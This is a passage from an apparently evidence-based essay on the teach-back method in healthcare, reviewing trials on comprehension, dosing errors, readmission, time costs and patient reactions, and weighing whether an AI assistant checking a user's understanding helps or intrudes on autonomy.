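The cataract result matters because most teach-back trials change several things at once. In Delft, patients who had a teach-back also had an extra conversation with a nurse and a second explanation of anything they had missed. In the Veterans Affairs trial, teach-back patients had 2.6 more minutes with a clinician. Any of these additions might improve comprehension even if the patient restated nothing.

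An attention control group would help separate these effects. Its patients would get the same extra time and explanation but would not have to restate anything. If they did as well as the teach-back group, the benefit would come from the extra teaching. Neither Delft nor the Veterans Affairs trial had such a group.

Chen and colleagues (2018) came closer with a study of 85 people caring for children aged one to six at an American dental clinic. Everyone received counselling with visual aids about how much fluoride toothpaste to use. For 43 of them, staff added teach-back to check that they knew the right amount. All the carers then applied toothpaste, and the researchers measured how far each amount was from the recommendation. Şenol and colleagues, who review the trial, report no statistically significant difference between the groups.

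This result is useful because the researchers measured something the carers did instead of marking their answers. It is also limited, because the right amount of toothpaste is easy to show in a picture and the carers may have had little left to learn. Teach-back has more to correct when the advice has several parts or includes a familiar phrase that can be misread, such as "three times a day".

The trial was also small. A study with about 43 people in each group has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results are spread. In Delft, the difference in average scores was 0.77 standard deviations at discharge and 0.49 a few days later. The toothpaste trial would probably have detected a difference of 0.77, but could easily have missed one of 0.49. Its result is therefore evidence against a large extra benefit for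 a simple task, but is only weak evidence about a moderate one.

Kandula and colleagues (2011) made a similar comparison among 171 people with type 2 diabetes at outpatient clinics. All received the same kind of education, and 58 also had teach-back. The teach-back group remembered more immediately afterwards, but no more than the others two weeks later. The study was not randomized, and Talevski and colleagues rated its quality as weak. Still, its results are consistent with those from Delft, where a large advantage at discharge had halved within four days.

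A longer course of teaching may have more lasting effects. In a randomized trial of 83 people with type 2 diabetes, Negarandeh and colleagues (2013) found that those who had teach-back in more than one education session knew more about their condition six weeks later than a control group did.

Studies of parents often combine even more elements. Şenol and colleagues describe an emergency-department trial in which 149 parents and guardians received either standard care or a package of plain language, a simplified handout, a dosing syringe and teach-back. Those who received the package were better at working out a safe dose of a common painkiller. A hospital could reasonably adopt the whole package on that evidence, but the trial can't show how much teach-back contributed, because some parents may have read the correct dose off the handout. Şenol and colleagues found this kind of bundling in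 five of the nine randomized trials they reviewed, and concluded that the independent effect of teach-back remains uncertain.

### Why the reviews disagree

Two reviews of teach-back may leave readers with opposite impressions. Talevski and colleagues found it effective in 19 of 20 studies published up to July 2019, while *Teach-Back in Clinical Communication*, a 2026 review by Vick, Pace and colleagues in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, found no consistent effect on knowledge. The reviews used different evidence and asked different questions, and the first is much less favourable to teach-back than the 19-of-20 figure makes it seem.

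Talevski and colleagues used vote counting, in which each study is counted as a success or a failure. A gain of 3 points in a large randomized trial counts as much as a gain of 30 in a small uncontrolled one. Of the 20 studies they reviewed, only nine were randomized controlled trials, and they rated seven as weak. Only six of the 20 had comprehension or retention of knowledge as a primary outcome. Others measured happiness in women with breast cancer, or anxiety in women awaiting a caesarean section.

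The six studies vary in quality. Four are by Griffey, Slater, Kandula and Negarandeh. The fifth was a before-and-after comparison of heart failure patients that the reviewers rated as weak. The sixth, by Waszak and colleagues (2018), followed 52 emergency patients and reported that all of them clearly understood how to take opioid painkillers after teach-back, but it had no comparison group. Because teach-back continues until the patient answers correctly, a perfect score mostly shows that staff completed the procedure.

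Mixed results can also be counted as positive. The advantage in Kandula's study had disappeared after two weeks. In a trial with 637 callers to an Australian telephone health service, Morony and colleagues (2018) found that callers in the teach-back group were more confident about acting on the advice and knew more about health services, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Talevski and colleagues counted only one of twenty studies as ineffective, so they must have counted at least one of these two as a success.

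Studies that measure several outcomes have more chances to find a significant difference by luck. If trials tested a useless method on four unrelated topics, with the usual 1 in 20 risk of a false positive on each, about 19 per cent of them would find a significant difference on at least one topic. Topics from the same discharge conversation are related, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk remains. The count of successful studies could be inflated further if researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

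Vote counting can also hide a real benefit. If teach-back gave everyone a small improvement, many small trials would fail to detect it, and a reviewer would count those trials as failures. A meta-analysis tries to avoid both errors by combining effect sizes and giving more weight to more precise studies.

Vick and colleagues meta-analysed randomized trials with adult patients and their caregivers. Şenol and colleagues report that the analysis found varied effects on knowledge, and improvements in some health behaviours and in self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do what the advice requires. The evidence for those improvements was of low or very low certainty, and the trials differed substantially. Greater confidence is welcome if the patient has understood correctly, but it may make a patient who has the dose wrong less likely to ask.

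"No consistent effect" is a weaker claim than "no effect". Trial results can be inconsistent because the method does nothing and chance produces the variation, because it works only in some conditions, or because one trial tests patients after five minutes and another after five weeks. The studies described above make differences in conditions and timing a more plausible explanation than chance. Gains are clear when researchers ask about the advice soon after staff have corrected patients' understanding of it. They shrink when the test comes later, covers more than patients restated, or follows good teaching in both groups. Nobody has yet varied these conditions systematically within one large trial, so this remains an interpretation.

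Other recent reviewers have been more optimistic about teach-back's effect on knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* lists knowledge among the outcomes that improved most consistently. However, it is a scoping review, designed mainly to map what researchers have studied, and it also calls for research on what teach-back contributes on its own. It is therefore not a good reason to reject the findings of a meta-analysis of randomized trials, even one based on weak evidence.

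Vick's result is a good reason to doubt that teach-back reliably leaves people knowing more weeks later, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a clinician can find and correct a patient's mistake on the spot. In Delft, the nurses' corrections were often as simple as telling a patient to take a medicine three times a day instead of two. A patient who goes home with the right dose has benefited, even if she has finished the course six weeks later and does no better on a knowledge test.

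## What teach-back does for errors, behaviour and health

The evidence for teach-back is strongest for patients' ability to restate their instructions, weaker for whether they follow them, and weakest for whether their health improves. Parents who received teach-back as part of a package of help measured their children's medicine much more accurately. It is uncertain whether teach-back keeps people out of hospital. In one large trial of repeated teaching and checking, patients with heart failure learned more and took better care of themselves, but went into hospital just as often.

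### Children's medicines

Liquid medicine for children is a good test of teach-back because a researcher can read the dose off the syringe and check it against the correct one. In 2008 Yin and colleagues published a randomized trial with 245 parents and other carers at an American children's emergency department. Staff gave one group plain-language instructions with pictograms (simple drawings) tailored to the child's prescription. They also demonstrated the dose, used teach-back and supplied a standard measuring device. The other group received the usual counselling.

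Şenol and colleagues report that 5.4 per cent of carers who had the package mismeasured a daily medicine by more than a fifth of the recommended dose, compared with 47.8 per cent of the others. For medicines taken only when needed, the figures were 15.6 and 40.0 per cent. Among carers who had the package, 9.3 per cent departed from the treatment plan for a daily medicine, compared with 38.0 per cent of the others. At these rates, a hospital would prevent one dosing error with a daily medicine for every two or three carers it taught.

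In *Health Literacy–Informed Communication to Reduce Discharge Medication Errors in Hospitalized Children*, Carroll, Johnson and colleagues (2024) tested a similar package with 198 carers of children aged six or under who were going home with a new liquid medicine. In the intervention group, a doctor or research assistant went through a pictogram sheet with each carer, used teach-back, demonstrated the dose and asked for a show-back, all in about five minutes. Two to three days later, carers in both groups drew up a dose at home and sent in a photograph of the syringe. The staff who read the photographs did not know which group each carer was in.

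Of the 79 carers who received the package and sent a photograph, 24 (30.4 per cent) got the dose wrong, compared with 39 of 72 (54.2 per cent) who received standard counselling. The difference is 23.8 percentage points, so staff had to give the package to about 4.2 carers to prevent one error.

But most of these errors were small. Carroll and colleagues counted any departure from the prescription as an error, and the average departure was 1.0 per cent with the package and 3.3 per cent without it. Only two carers with the package and nine without it were off by more than 10 per cent. Staff had to teach ten carers to prevent one error that large (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 68). Ten is probably the more useful figure, because most of the children were taking antibiotics or similar drugs, for which a dose 3 per cent too large rarely matters.

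The two groups also differed from the start. Carers who had the package scored higher on a health literacy test, and fewer of them spoke Spanish (8 per cent against 19 per cent). When the researchers adjusted for such differences, the gap in average error shrank from 2.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The package still seems to have helped, but the unadjusted figures probably overstate how much.

The carers' answers to questions about the medicine are poor evidence of what they remembered, because the researchers had encouraged them to consult the sheet while answering. The largest gain was in naming at least two side effects, which 79 per cent could do with the package and 19 per cent without it, but the side effects were printed on the sheet. The answers are still good evidence that a clear sheet is useful at home.

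### The trial with missing parents

The emergency-department trial of 149 parents and guardians mentioned earlier, *Medication Education for Dosing Safety (MEDS)* (Naureckas Li, Camargo and colleagues, 2020), has a more serious weakness. Researchers telephoned the families two to three days after discharge and asked what dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen) or ibuprofen they would give. Of the parents who had received the package, 25 of 35 (71 per cent) named a safe dose, compared with 28 of the 62 (45 per cent) who had not.

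The researchers assigned 66 families to the package and 83 to standard care, but they reached only 53 per cent of the package group by phone, compared with 75 per cent of the standard-care group. If the parents who answered were the more organized ones, the package would look more effective than it was. The package group's figure would fall from 71 to 59 per cent if the parents in both groups who did not answer knew a safe dose as often as those who answered after standard care. If none of the parents who did not answer knew a safe dose, the figures would be 38 per cent for the package and 34 per cent for standard care, and the benefit would nearly vanish. The truth is probably somewhere between the published result and this worst case.

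At the second call, five to seven days after discharge, the figures were 74 and 54 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This does not show that the benefit faded, because at the first call the research assistant had corrected every parent who gave an unsafe dose, so many in the comparison group had also received some teaching.

### What the check adds to the package

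All three trials combined teach-back with other changes, but there is some evidence of what teach-back contributed. Carroll and colleagues gave everyone a measuring syringe, so the syringe cannot explain the difference between their groups, though it may explain some of the difference in the other two trials.

Naureckas Li and colleagues recorded how parents did at the check itself. Parents had just received a one-page handout with their child's dose and watched someone measure it, but only 48 of 64 (75 per cent) measured it correctly the first time. The rest needed a second or third round. Without the show-back, a quarter of these parents would presumably have gone home with a wrong dose in mind, even after unusually clear teaching. This is more direct evidence for the check than the comparison between the groups, because it shows errors that remained after the handout and demonstration.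 It does not show how many of the corrections lasted. Two or three days later, 10 of the 35 parents reached by telephone could not name a safe dose, although the method requires everyone to finish with the right one.

Demonstration seems to be an important part of teaching people to measure a dose. AHRQ PSNet's *Liquid medication dosing errors in children* (2014) summarizes a later study by Yin and colleagues, in which parents made fewer errors if emergency staff had demonstrated with a real dosing instrument. Counselling alone did not seem to help. In Chen's toothpaste trial, adding teach-back to visual aids made no significant difference.

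The package was also less effective when ordinary staff delivered it. In *Analysis of a Medication Safety Intervention in the Pediatric Emergency Department*, Samuels-Kalow, Tassone and colleagues (2024) trained doctors and nurses to use the method from the 2020 trial and followed 256 families through four successive periods. Before the training, 65 per cent of parents made an error when asked about the dose and how often to give it. The figure fell to 52 per cent after the first round of training and 49 per cent after the second, then rose to 57 per cent once the research team stopped helping.

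Many of those parents were describing a dose they had not needed to give. Errors with medicines that families had actually used changed less. Before the training, 37 per cent of families made such an error, compared with 37 per cent after the first round and 27 per cent after the second. That drop could easily be due to chance.

Between the two rounds, clinicians told the researchers that teach-back was ideal but took too long, and the second round placed more emphasis on demonstrating the dose. Errors did not rise. This does not show that teach-back was unnecessary, because the researchers improved the handout and gave staff more support at the same time, and each period had only about 65 families. A hospital that adopts such a package should expect busy staff to drop the teach-back questions first.

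### How certain the paediatric evidence is

Şenol and colleagues rated the evidence from nine randomized trials with GRADE, a standard system for judging how far to trust a body of research. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high", and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as flawed methods, conflicting results or too few participants. "Moderate" means the true effect is probably close to the estimate. "Low" means the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate, and "very low" means it probably is substantially different.

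| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and safe dosing | 2 | 443 | Moderate |
| Knowledge of the medicine or safe dose | 3 | 592 | Low |
| Asthma control | 1 | 398 | Low |
| Long-term blood sugar | 1 | 60 | Low |
| Hospital and other care for asthma | 2 | 424 | Very low |
| Tooth and mouth care | 2 | 163 | Very low |
| Diabetes self-care | 1 | 60 | Very low |
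| Carers' confidence (self-efficacy) | 1 | 60 | Very low |

Perhaps surprisingly, the evidence on dosing is rated higher than the evidence on knowledge. Researchers in two trials could inspect a measured dose, whereas the findings on knowledge relied on telephone calls and surveys that missed many people. The ratings apply to the packages as staff delivered them, not to teach-back itself.

The asthma result may not be due to teach-back. Among 398 preschool children, those whose families received home sessions and supportive calls had much lower odds of going into hospital than those whose only asthma education came from their nursery programme (odds ratio 0.36). But teach-back was such a minor part of the intervention that Şenol and colleagues had to check the trial's protocol to confirm it was included. Regular visits from an asthma educator could explain the result on their own.

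The diabetes trial has a better comparison, since one group of children and mothers had teach-back, another had multimedia lessons and a third had routine education. HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over two or three months, fell from 8.5 per cent to 5.6 with teach-back and to 5.7 with multimedia. Şenol and colleagues find falls of this size hard to believe after brief lessons. An average of 5.6 per cent would be normal in children without diabetes. Even if the figures are right, they favour good teaching of either kind over routine education and show no advantage for teach-back over multimedia.

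### Hospital readmission

Hospitals have a strong interest in whether teach-back prevents readmission, usually defined as another hospital stay within 30 days of discharge. The most favourable estimate comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of Discharge Education With the Teach-Back Method on 30-Day Readmission*. They found five studies and could combine three, which gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.55 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 0.91).

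This is a 45 per cent reduction in the odds of readmission, although Oh and colleagues describe it as a reduction in readmission itself. If 20 per cent of patients would ordinarily return, an odds ratio of 0.55 would lower this to about 12 per cent, a fall of two fifths. The ends of the interval correspond to 8 and 19 per cent, so the data fit anything from a large benefit to a trivial one.

The risk of bias is a bigger problem than the statistical uncertainty. Oh and colleagues judged the studies to be at high risk of selection bias, meaning that patients who had teach-back may have differed from the others in ways that affected their chances of returning. Combining biased studies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. The three results agreed closely, but three studies are too few for that to be reassuring, and they may share the same bias.

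Later work has not settled whether teach-back reduces readmissions. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* covers 18 studies, 13 of them on heart failure, and reports inconsistent findings on readmission. A rural hospital project recorded a 37 per cent fall in readmissions after introducing a care plan that included teach-back. That fall is hard to attribute to teach-back because the plan also contained other measures, and because hospitals often start such projects after an unusually bad period, when readmissions would probably have fallen anyway. Another review, *Post Discharge mHealth and Teach-Back Communication Effectiveness on Hospital Readmissions*, reports that readmissions fell by almost half with teach-back, but advises hospitals to combine it with their other programmes for reducing readmission. Combining them may be sensible, but it makes the contribution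 of teach-back harder to measure.

White and colleagues (2013) used teach-back with 276 heart failure patients. They recorded who answered correctly in hospital and, according to Seely and colleagues, about a week after discharge. Patients who were taught for longer remembered more, but those who answered correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted for any cause (p = 0.775).

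Since everyone in this study had teach-back, it can't show whether the method prevents readmission. But in heart failure, a correct restatement seems to do very little to predict whether a patient will return to hospital. Patients return for many reasons, including infections and the progress of the disease, and one who understands her diet and tablets perfectly can still be readmitted for any of them. With only 276 patients, though, White could have missed a modest relationship.

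### Repeated teaching in heart failure

Two randomized trials led by Darren DeWalt followed patients for a year, long enough for better habits to affect their health. DeWalt, Malone and colleagues (2006) reported the smaller one in *A heart failure self-management program for patients of all literacy levels*. They taught patients to weigh themselves daily, since sudden weight gain can mean that fluid is building up, and to adjust their dose of diuretic (a drug that removes fluid) accordingly. They gave patients picture-based materials and a digital scale, and phoned them regularly.

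The trial had 123 patients at a single site. At the end, 88 per cent of the trained group reported weighing themselves daily, compared with 21 per cent of those who had received a brochure. Hospital stays and deaths were 44 per cent less frequent in the trained group. That figure depended on statistical adjustment for differences between the groups, and the staff who recorded the outcomes knew who had received the training.

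*Comparison of a one-time educational intervention to a teach-to-goal educational intervention* (DeWalt, Broucksou and colleagues, 2009) describes the larger trial, which was a harder test because everyone received a 40-minute session written for people with limited literacy, a workbook and a digital scale. Half also received teach-to-goal, which added 20 minutes on adjusting the diuretic. Over the following year, an educator telephoned them to continue the teaching and checking and to help with obstacles at home.

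Baker, Dewalt and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of progressive, reinforcing telephone education and counseling*, report one-month results for the 605 participants. The teach-to-goal group, which had five to eight calls during that month, learned more about heart failure and salt than the group that had only a single session. Its self-care score rose from 4.8 to 7.6, while the single-session group's rose from 5.2 to 6.7. The teach-to-goal group's quality of life also improved, from 58.5 to 64.6, but the single-session group started at 64.7 and stayed about the same, so some of this gain may have been a return to normal after a poor start.

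Over the full year, the groups had almost the same rate of hospital stays and deaths (ratio 1.01, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.22). The difference in quality of life had also narrowed by the twelfth month. Unlike most studies of teach-back, this trial was large and long enough for the lack of a health benefit to be informative. Its results rule out a reduction anywhere near the 44 per cent seen in the smaller trial.

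The comparison group had a better lesson than most patients get, and the first session may have provided most of the available benefit, so the study does not show that teaching heart failure patients is useless. Further rounds of checking might likewise do little for health outcomes when an adviser already explains things well.

Among patients with low literacy, the rate of hospital stays and deaths was 25 per cent lower with repeated teaching, while among the others it was 22 per cent higher. Neither result was significant on its own, and the difference between them was only just significant (p = 0.048). Baker and colleagues found that knowledge and self-care improved about equally at all literacy levels, so if the difference is real, it is not obviously because people with low literacy need more repetition to understand. I.M. Matters (2010) describes another heart failure trial in which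 self-management counselling showed no clear benefit over education with follow-up calls, apart from a similar hint of benefit among low-income patients. These findings justify a trial designed for disadvantaged patients, but they are too weak to justify checking understanding only in those patients.

### Doctors who check and patients who do well

Advocates of teach-back often cite a much smaller study of diabetes, *Closing the loop*, by Dean Schillinger and colleagues (2003). They recorded 38 doctors at a public hospital in San Francisco talking with 74 patients who had diabetes and low health literacy. The doctors checked recall or comprehension for only 15 of 124 new concepts (12 per cent). According to UCSF's *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients*, some doctors asked patients to restate instructions and others asked them to respond to the new information. Visits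 with a check were no longer than visits without one.

Patients whose doctors checked that they had understood were more likely to have good blood sugar control, which the researchers defined as an HbA1c no higher than the group's average of 8.6 per cent. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 15.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.07 to 110.78).

The interval is so wide because doctors checked in only 12 of the 61 visits that the researchers analysed. Before adjustment, the odds ratio was 8.96, with an interval from 1.1 to 74.9. Those figures would result if 11 of the 12 patients whose doctors checked had good control, compared with 27 of the other 49. That is 92% against 55%, a large difference but far less than ninefold, because odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common. If one more of the 12 had had poor control, the odds ratio would have dropped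 to about 4 and the interval would have included 1, the value for no association. The adjusted odds ratio depends on the same 12 patients.

Even a precise estimate would not show that checking lowered anyone's blood sugar. Doctors who check may also be better at choosing drugs or arranging follow-up, or they may find it easier to check with patients who are engaged and already doing well. A single question in one recorded visit could hardly change a measure that builds up over months, so the check probably reflects how the doctor generally works. The study is useful as evidence that doctors rarely checked and as a reason to run a trial, but not for predicting what would happen if a hospital or a piece of software began asking the question.

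### Why health may not follow understanding

Misunderstanding seems to affect what people do. Carroll and colleagues cite a study in which parents who misunderstood their child's discharge instructions had about nine times the odds of failing to follow them. Complicated treatment plans may explain some of that association, because they are harder both to understand and to carry out. Vick's meta-analysis found improvements in self-efficacy and some health behaviours, though the evidence was weak.

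But patients need more than understanding. The woman with the skin infection may know when to take her capsules but be unable to pay for them. She may know to come back if the redness spreads but have no way of getting to the hospital on Saturday night. A nurse interviewed by Samuels-Kalow and colleagues said that parents often had nothing at home to measure a dose with, because over-the-counter medicines did not come with a syringe. A restatement can reveal such obstacles, as with the mother whose daughter's school would not give the lunchtime dose, but someone still has to address them.

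Motivation also limits what teach-back can do. Patients can learn which foods are full of salt and go on eating them, or stop an antibiotic on the fourth day because they feel well. Memory also fades, as the telephone calls in Delft and in the 2020 dosing trial showed, and patients with heart failure have to make the right decision every morning for years. Teach-back probably works best for a short, specific task that the patient will start the same day, which may be one reason the results are so much better for children's medicines than for chronic disease.

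Use of health care is also an ambiguous measure of success. The Australian helpline trial, *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, found modest evidence that callers with inadequate health literacy were more likely to ring again if the nurse had used teach-back. These callers may have been more confused, or more willing to ask for help when they needed it. A patient who has understood her warning signs will sometimes return to hospital when she would otherwise have stayed at home, and her return would count as a failure in a study of readmissions.

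Finally, a real benefit may be too rare for a trial to detect. Suppose 1,000 patients go home with a skin infection and 50 of them get worse. In Delft, about half of patients could not give all their warning signs a few days after an ordinary discharge, compared with three in ten after teach-back. At those rates, about 25 of the 50 would be unsure when to return after an ordinary discharge, and 15 after teach-back. If two in five of the unsure patients came back dangerously late, there would be ten late returns without teach-back and six with it. Preventing four late returns per thousand patients would be well worth a minute or two of a nurse's time with each patient. But researchers would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group, more than thirty times as many as in Delft, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

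## What a check costs the user in time, patience and autonomy

Even a teach-back of a minute or two gives little beyond reassurance to the many people who had already understood the advice. Patients mostly accept being questioned this way if the clinician does it well, though some find it condescending. Requiring people to pass a check before they can go on raises the harder question of whether an adviser should be testing an adult at all.

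### Minutes per misunderstanding prevented

In Delft, nurses spent an average of 99 seconds on each teach-back. At discharge, the share of patients with a comprehension deficit was 37.1 percentage points lower with teach-back than without it. The nurses therefore checked about 2.7 patients, and spent 4.4 minutes in conversation (99 seconds divided by 0.371), for each patient they spared a deficit. Two to four days later, the difference was 19.0 points, or 5.3 patients and 8.7 minutes for each deficit avoided.

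The later figure is more useful, but rough. With sampling error alone, it could be anywhere from about 6 to 17 minutes, and the calculation gives a half-remembered follow-up appointment the same weight as a forgotten warning sign.

Mahajan and colleagues also report that times varied widely around the average, from 21 seconds to almost nine minutes, with a median of 1 minute 25 seconds. If the long teach-backs were mostly those in which the nurse had to explain something again, much of the time went to the patients who needed it.

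The time it takes to prevent one deficit depends heavily on how often people misunderstand. In Delft, about half of patients had a deficit after an ordinary discharge. If only one in ten did, and each check took as long and removed the same proportion of deficits, preventing one would take about 22 minutes of conversation if deficits were measured at discharge, or 46 minutes if they were measured a few days later. Misunderstanding would often be this rare with simple advice.

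Teach-back takes up clinicians' time too. *Improving Patient Health Literacy During Telehealth Visits Through Remote Teach-Back Methods Training*, a pilot study of video and telephone visits, found that time was the barrier residents mentioned most often. An AI assistant has no patients waiting, so almost all of the burden falls on the user.

No one has measured how long a typed teach-back takes, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose the woman with the skin infection types: "I'll take one at half past nine, one about half past four and one before bed, for seven days. I'll come back the same day if the redness goes past the line or I feel feverish or shivery." Typing those 38 words would take 65 seconds at 35 words a minute, and reading the question and the reply might bring the total to a minute and a half, about the same as in Delft. At 15 words a minute, the typing alone would take two and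 a half minutes. Dictating the answer at an ordinary speaking pace would take under 20 seconds.

A check may feel longer with an AI assistant than it did in Delft, where teach-back lengthened a conversation of just over three minutes by about half. A user can read a 150-word answer in about 40 seconds, so a check lasting a minute and a half would more than triple the length of the exchange.

A narrower question takes much less time to answer. Kemp, Floyd and colleagues (2008) point out in *Patients Prefer the Method of “Tell Back-Collaborative Inquiry” to Assess Understanding* that asking a patient with a throat infection how long to take the antibiotic takes little longer than asking whether she has understood. The woman with the skin infection could type the time of her second capsule in a few seconds, and her answer would expose the mistake she made with the nurse.

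### How patients feel about being asked

The Veterans Affairs trial gives the best evidence on how people react to a check they cannot skip. Patients in the repeat-back group could not sign the consent form until they had satisfactorily explained its key elements in their own words. *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014) compares the two groups' answers to a questionnaire given immediately after the consent process. The table shows the percentage of patients who strongly agreed with a favourable statement on each subject.

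| Subject | Repeat back | Standard consent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a decision | 88 | 88 |
| Satisfaction with the consent process | 90 | 87 |
| Ease of understanding | 69 | 67 |
| Right amount of information on reasons for surgery | 85 | 87 |
| Right amount on benefits | 87 | 86 |
| Right amount on risks | 87 | 84 |
| Right amount on alternatives | 80 | 69 |

Only the difference on alternatives was statistically significant (p = 0.01). With seven comparisons, the chance of at least one result that strong would be up to 7 per cent even if repeat back changed nothing, so this is weak evidence at most. More usefully, the requirement did not annoy people much. With 575 patients, satisfaction is unlikely to have fallen by more than two or three points.

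These patients were not typical of people who use AI assistants. Ninety-two per cent were men, their average age was about 62, and all were facing an operation, an obvious reason for a formal check. They may also have hesitated to criticize the hospital that was about to operate on them.

If clinicians followed the signing rule, they could not simply accept a wrong answer and move on. That makes a missing correction step a less likely reason for the trial's main result, a gain in comprehension of only three points.

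Emergency patients seem less tolerant of teach-back. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* (Gorlick, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) covers seven studies of teach-back, which it summarizes as showing better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction. In one study, patients found the method "condescending". The review gives no figures for the drop in satisfaction, so it could be small. Seely and colleagues, however, cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Yen and colleagues in which none of the studies reported any harm from teach-back, though studies that don't ask about irritation or shame are unlikely to detect much of either.

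The disagreement may come partly from the setting. Someone who has waited five hours with a sprained wrist wants to go home, and may see the nurse's questions as one more delay. A person who asks an AI assistant a quick question is probably more like the emergency patient than like the man about to have surgery.

Checking understanding can cause shame as well as impatience. Participants in *Like a dialogue* (2016), a study of teach-back in the emergency department, broadly supported the method and thought it would help them remember key information. But those with limited literacy worried that the clinician would judge them. A nurse on an Australian helpline for parents, quoted in *Enhancing communication skills for telehealth*, thought that a caller who could not restate the advice had felt embarrassed and "put on the spot". Some of the helpline's nurses felt they were imposing teach-back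 on callers, and many struggled to find words that sounded natural.

People with limited health literacy may nevertheless appreciate being asked. In the later trial on an Australian helpline, *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back*, callers with inadequate health literacy tended to rate nurses who used teach-back higher for listening to what mattered to them (odds ratio 2.30, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.98 to 5.42). The difference was slight among other callers (1.12). The wide interval makes the result uncertain, but it goes against the idea that a check mainly humiliates the people who struggle most.

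### The effect of wording

Kemp and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question that checks understanding affects how people feel about it. They recruited 100 adults from the waiting rooms of two family practices in Tennessee and showed them a video in which an actor playing a doctor explained a blood clot in the leg and its treatment. In a second video, the same actor checked the viewer's understanding in three ways. The yes-or-no version was "I've given you a lot of information. Do you understand?" In the directive version, the doctor stressed that the patient must do exactly as she had explained, then asked what the patient understood. In the collaborative version, she acknowledged that the patient was probably worried and had heard a lot, and said it would help her to hear what the patient understood.

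Participants marked on a line scored from 0 to 15 how much they would like their own doctor to ask in each way. The collaborative version averaged 12.0, the yes-or-no question 9.3 and the directive version 9.1. Their ratings of how well each question would show whether they "get it" followed the same pattern, at 11.4, 8.5 and 8.4.

People liked the collaborative request more than the directive request or the simple yes-or-no question, which they liked about equally. So they did not object to restating advice as such. It is unclear which part of the collaborative wording explains the preference, because it differed from the directive wording in its sympathy, its excuse for forgetting and its reason for asking.

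The main weakness of the study by Kemp and colleagues is that no participant had to answer. The researchers acknowledge that a patient who has just got something wrong in front of a doctor might feel differently. The wording may also be less effective coming from software. A doctor who says an answer would help her is asking the patient for a small favour, but users may not believe an AI assistant that says the same thing. Some users, though, may find it easier to be wrong when no person is watching.

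### When the question becomes a nuisance

A patient may go through teach-back once or twice a year, but someone who uses an AI assistant every day could be checked several times a week. People who see the same prompt repeatedly tend to get past it with as little attention as possible, as most do with cookie notices.

Consent forms show that a compulsory step can achieve little once it becomes routine. *Hospitals look to improve informed consent process* (O'Reilly, 2007) cites a National Quality Forum report that 60 to 70 per cent of patients do not read or understand these forms, and that nearly half cannot recall the exact nature of their operation, though presumably all of them signed. Restating an answer takes more effort than signing a form, but a user in a hurry can copy a sentence from the assistant's answer and paste it back. If nineteen checks out of twenty turn up no mistake, she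 has good reason to treat the twentieth as a formality too.

Clinicians had mixed feelings about iMedConsent, the Veterans Affairs program that prompted them to ask patients to restate what they had been told. Ellen Fox, who directed the agency's ethics centre, told O'Reilly that clinicians who already took time to inform patients found the program helpful, while those who had not might see it as an extra burden. Users could react similarly. Someone who already reads advice carefully may not mind an occasional question about it, but someone who skims is likely to find it tiresome, though she would gain more from it.

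Users' ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether a check is worth having. The emergency studies that Gorlick and colleagues reviewed found better comprehension but lower satisfaction, and there is no reason to expect software to be different. A developer who relied on ratings might remove a check because of the effort that made it useful. But irritation is also a real drawback, and users who dislike the check enough will take their next question somewhere without one.

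### Does a check respect the person?

Decades before she became a literacy campaigner, Toni Cordell agreed to an operation that her doctor described as "an easy repair". O'Reilly reports that Cordell was a slow reader and too ashamed to ask questions, so she signed the consent papers without understanding them. She learned what the operation was months later, when a nurse asked how she had been since her hysterectomy.

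Cordell did not know she was agreeing to have her womb removed, so she did not choose it, even though nobody overruled or threatened her. Cases like hers are the basis of the argument that checking serves autonomy, a person's ability to run her own life by her own values. A person can weigh an option against her values only if she roughly understands what it is. Seely and colleagues describe the equivalent rule in medical ethics, that consent is valid only if the patient has the capacity to decide, has understood the relevant information and agrees voluntarily. Since people often fail to notice their own misunderstandings, a check can reveal errors they could not easily find themselves.

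The argument is strongest when someone else will act on the person's answer. A surgeon needs permission to cut and has to make sure that the permission is real. An AI assistant doesn't need permission to explain how to space antibiotic capsules. If the woman with the skin infection misunderstands, she makes a mistake, but nobody has done anything to her without her consent. A check would still help her carry out her own plan, which is a good reason to ask but a weaker one than the surgeon's. The surgeon's reason also applies when an assistant acts for the user, for example by cancelling her insurance or moving her savings on her instructions.

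A user can pass a check by showing that she understands the advice, whether or not she means to follow it. The objection that checking is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with an adult for her own good, is partly a mistake about what a check tests. Suppose the woman says, "I know the infection may come back if I stop early, but the capsules make me sick and I'm stopping on Thursday." She has passed because she understands the advice. She has also decided against it, which Seely and colleagues count among a patient's rights even when clinicians think the treatment is justified. An adviser who kept asking until she promised to finish the course would be pressing her to agree.

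Even a check that tests only understanding can be disrespectful. Some adults do not want the information. A man with cancer may decide not to hear his chances of survival, and making him recite them would be cruel. An expert who has to explain an answer back, such as a pharmacist looking up a dose, will reasonably conclude that the assistant has taken her for a beginner. Another objection is that making help conditional on passing a test is coercive, because it uses a person's need for help to make her do something she has not agreed to.

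### Required and offered checks

These objections apply mostly to checks that users must pass before going on. If the assistant only offers a check, the man with cancer and the pharmacist can both decline it and continue, though the pharmacist loses a second or two and may be slightly annoyed.

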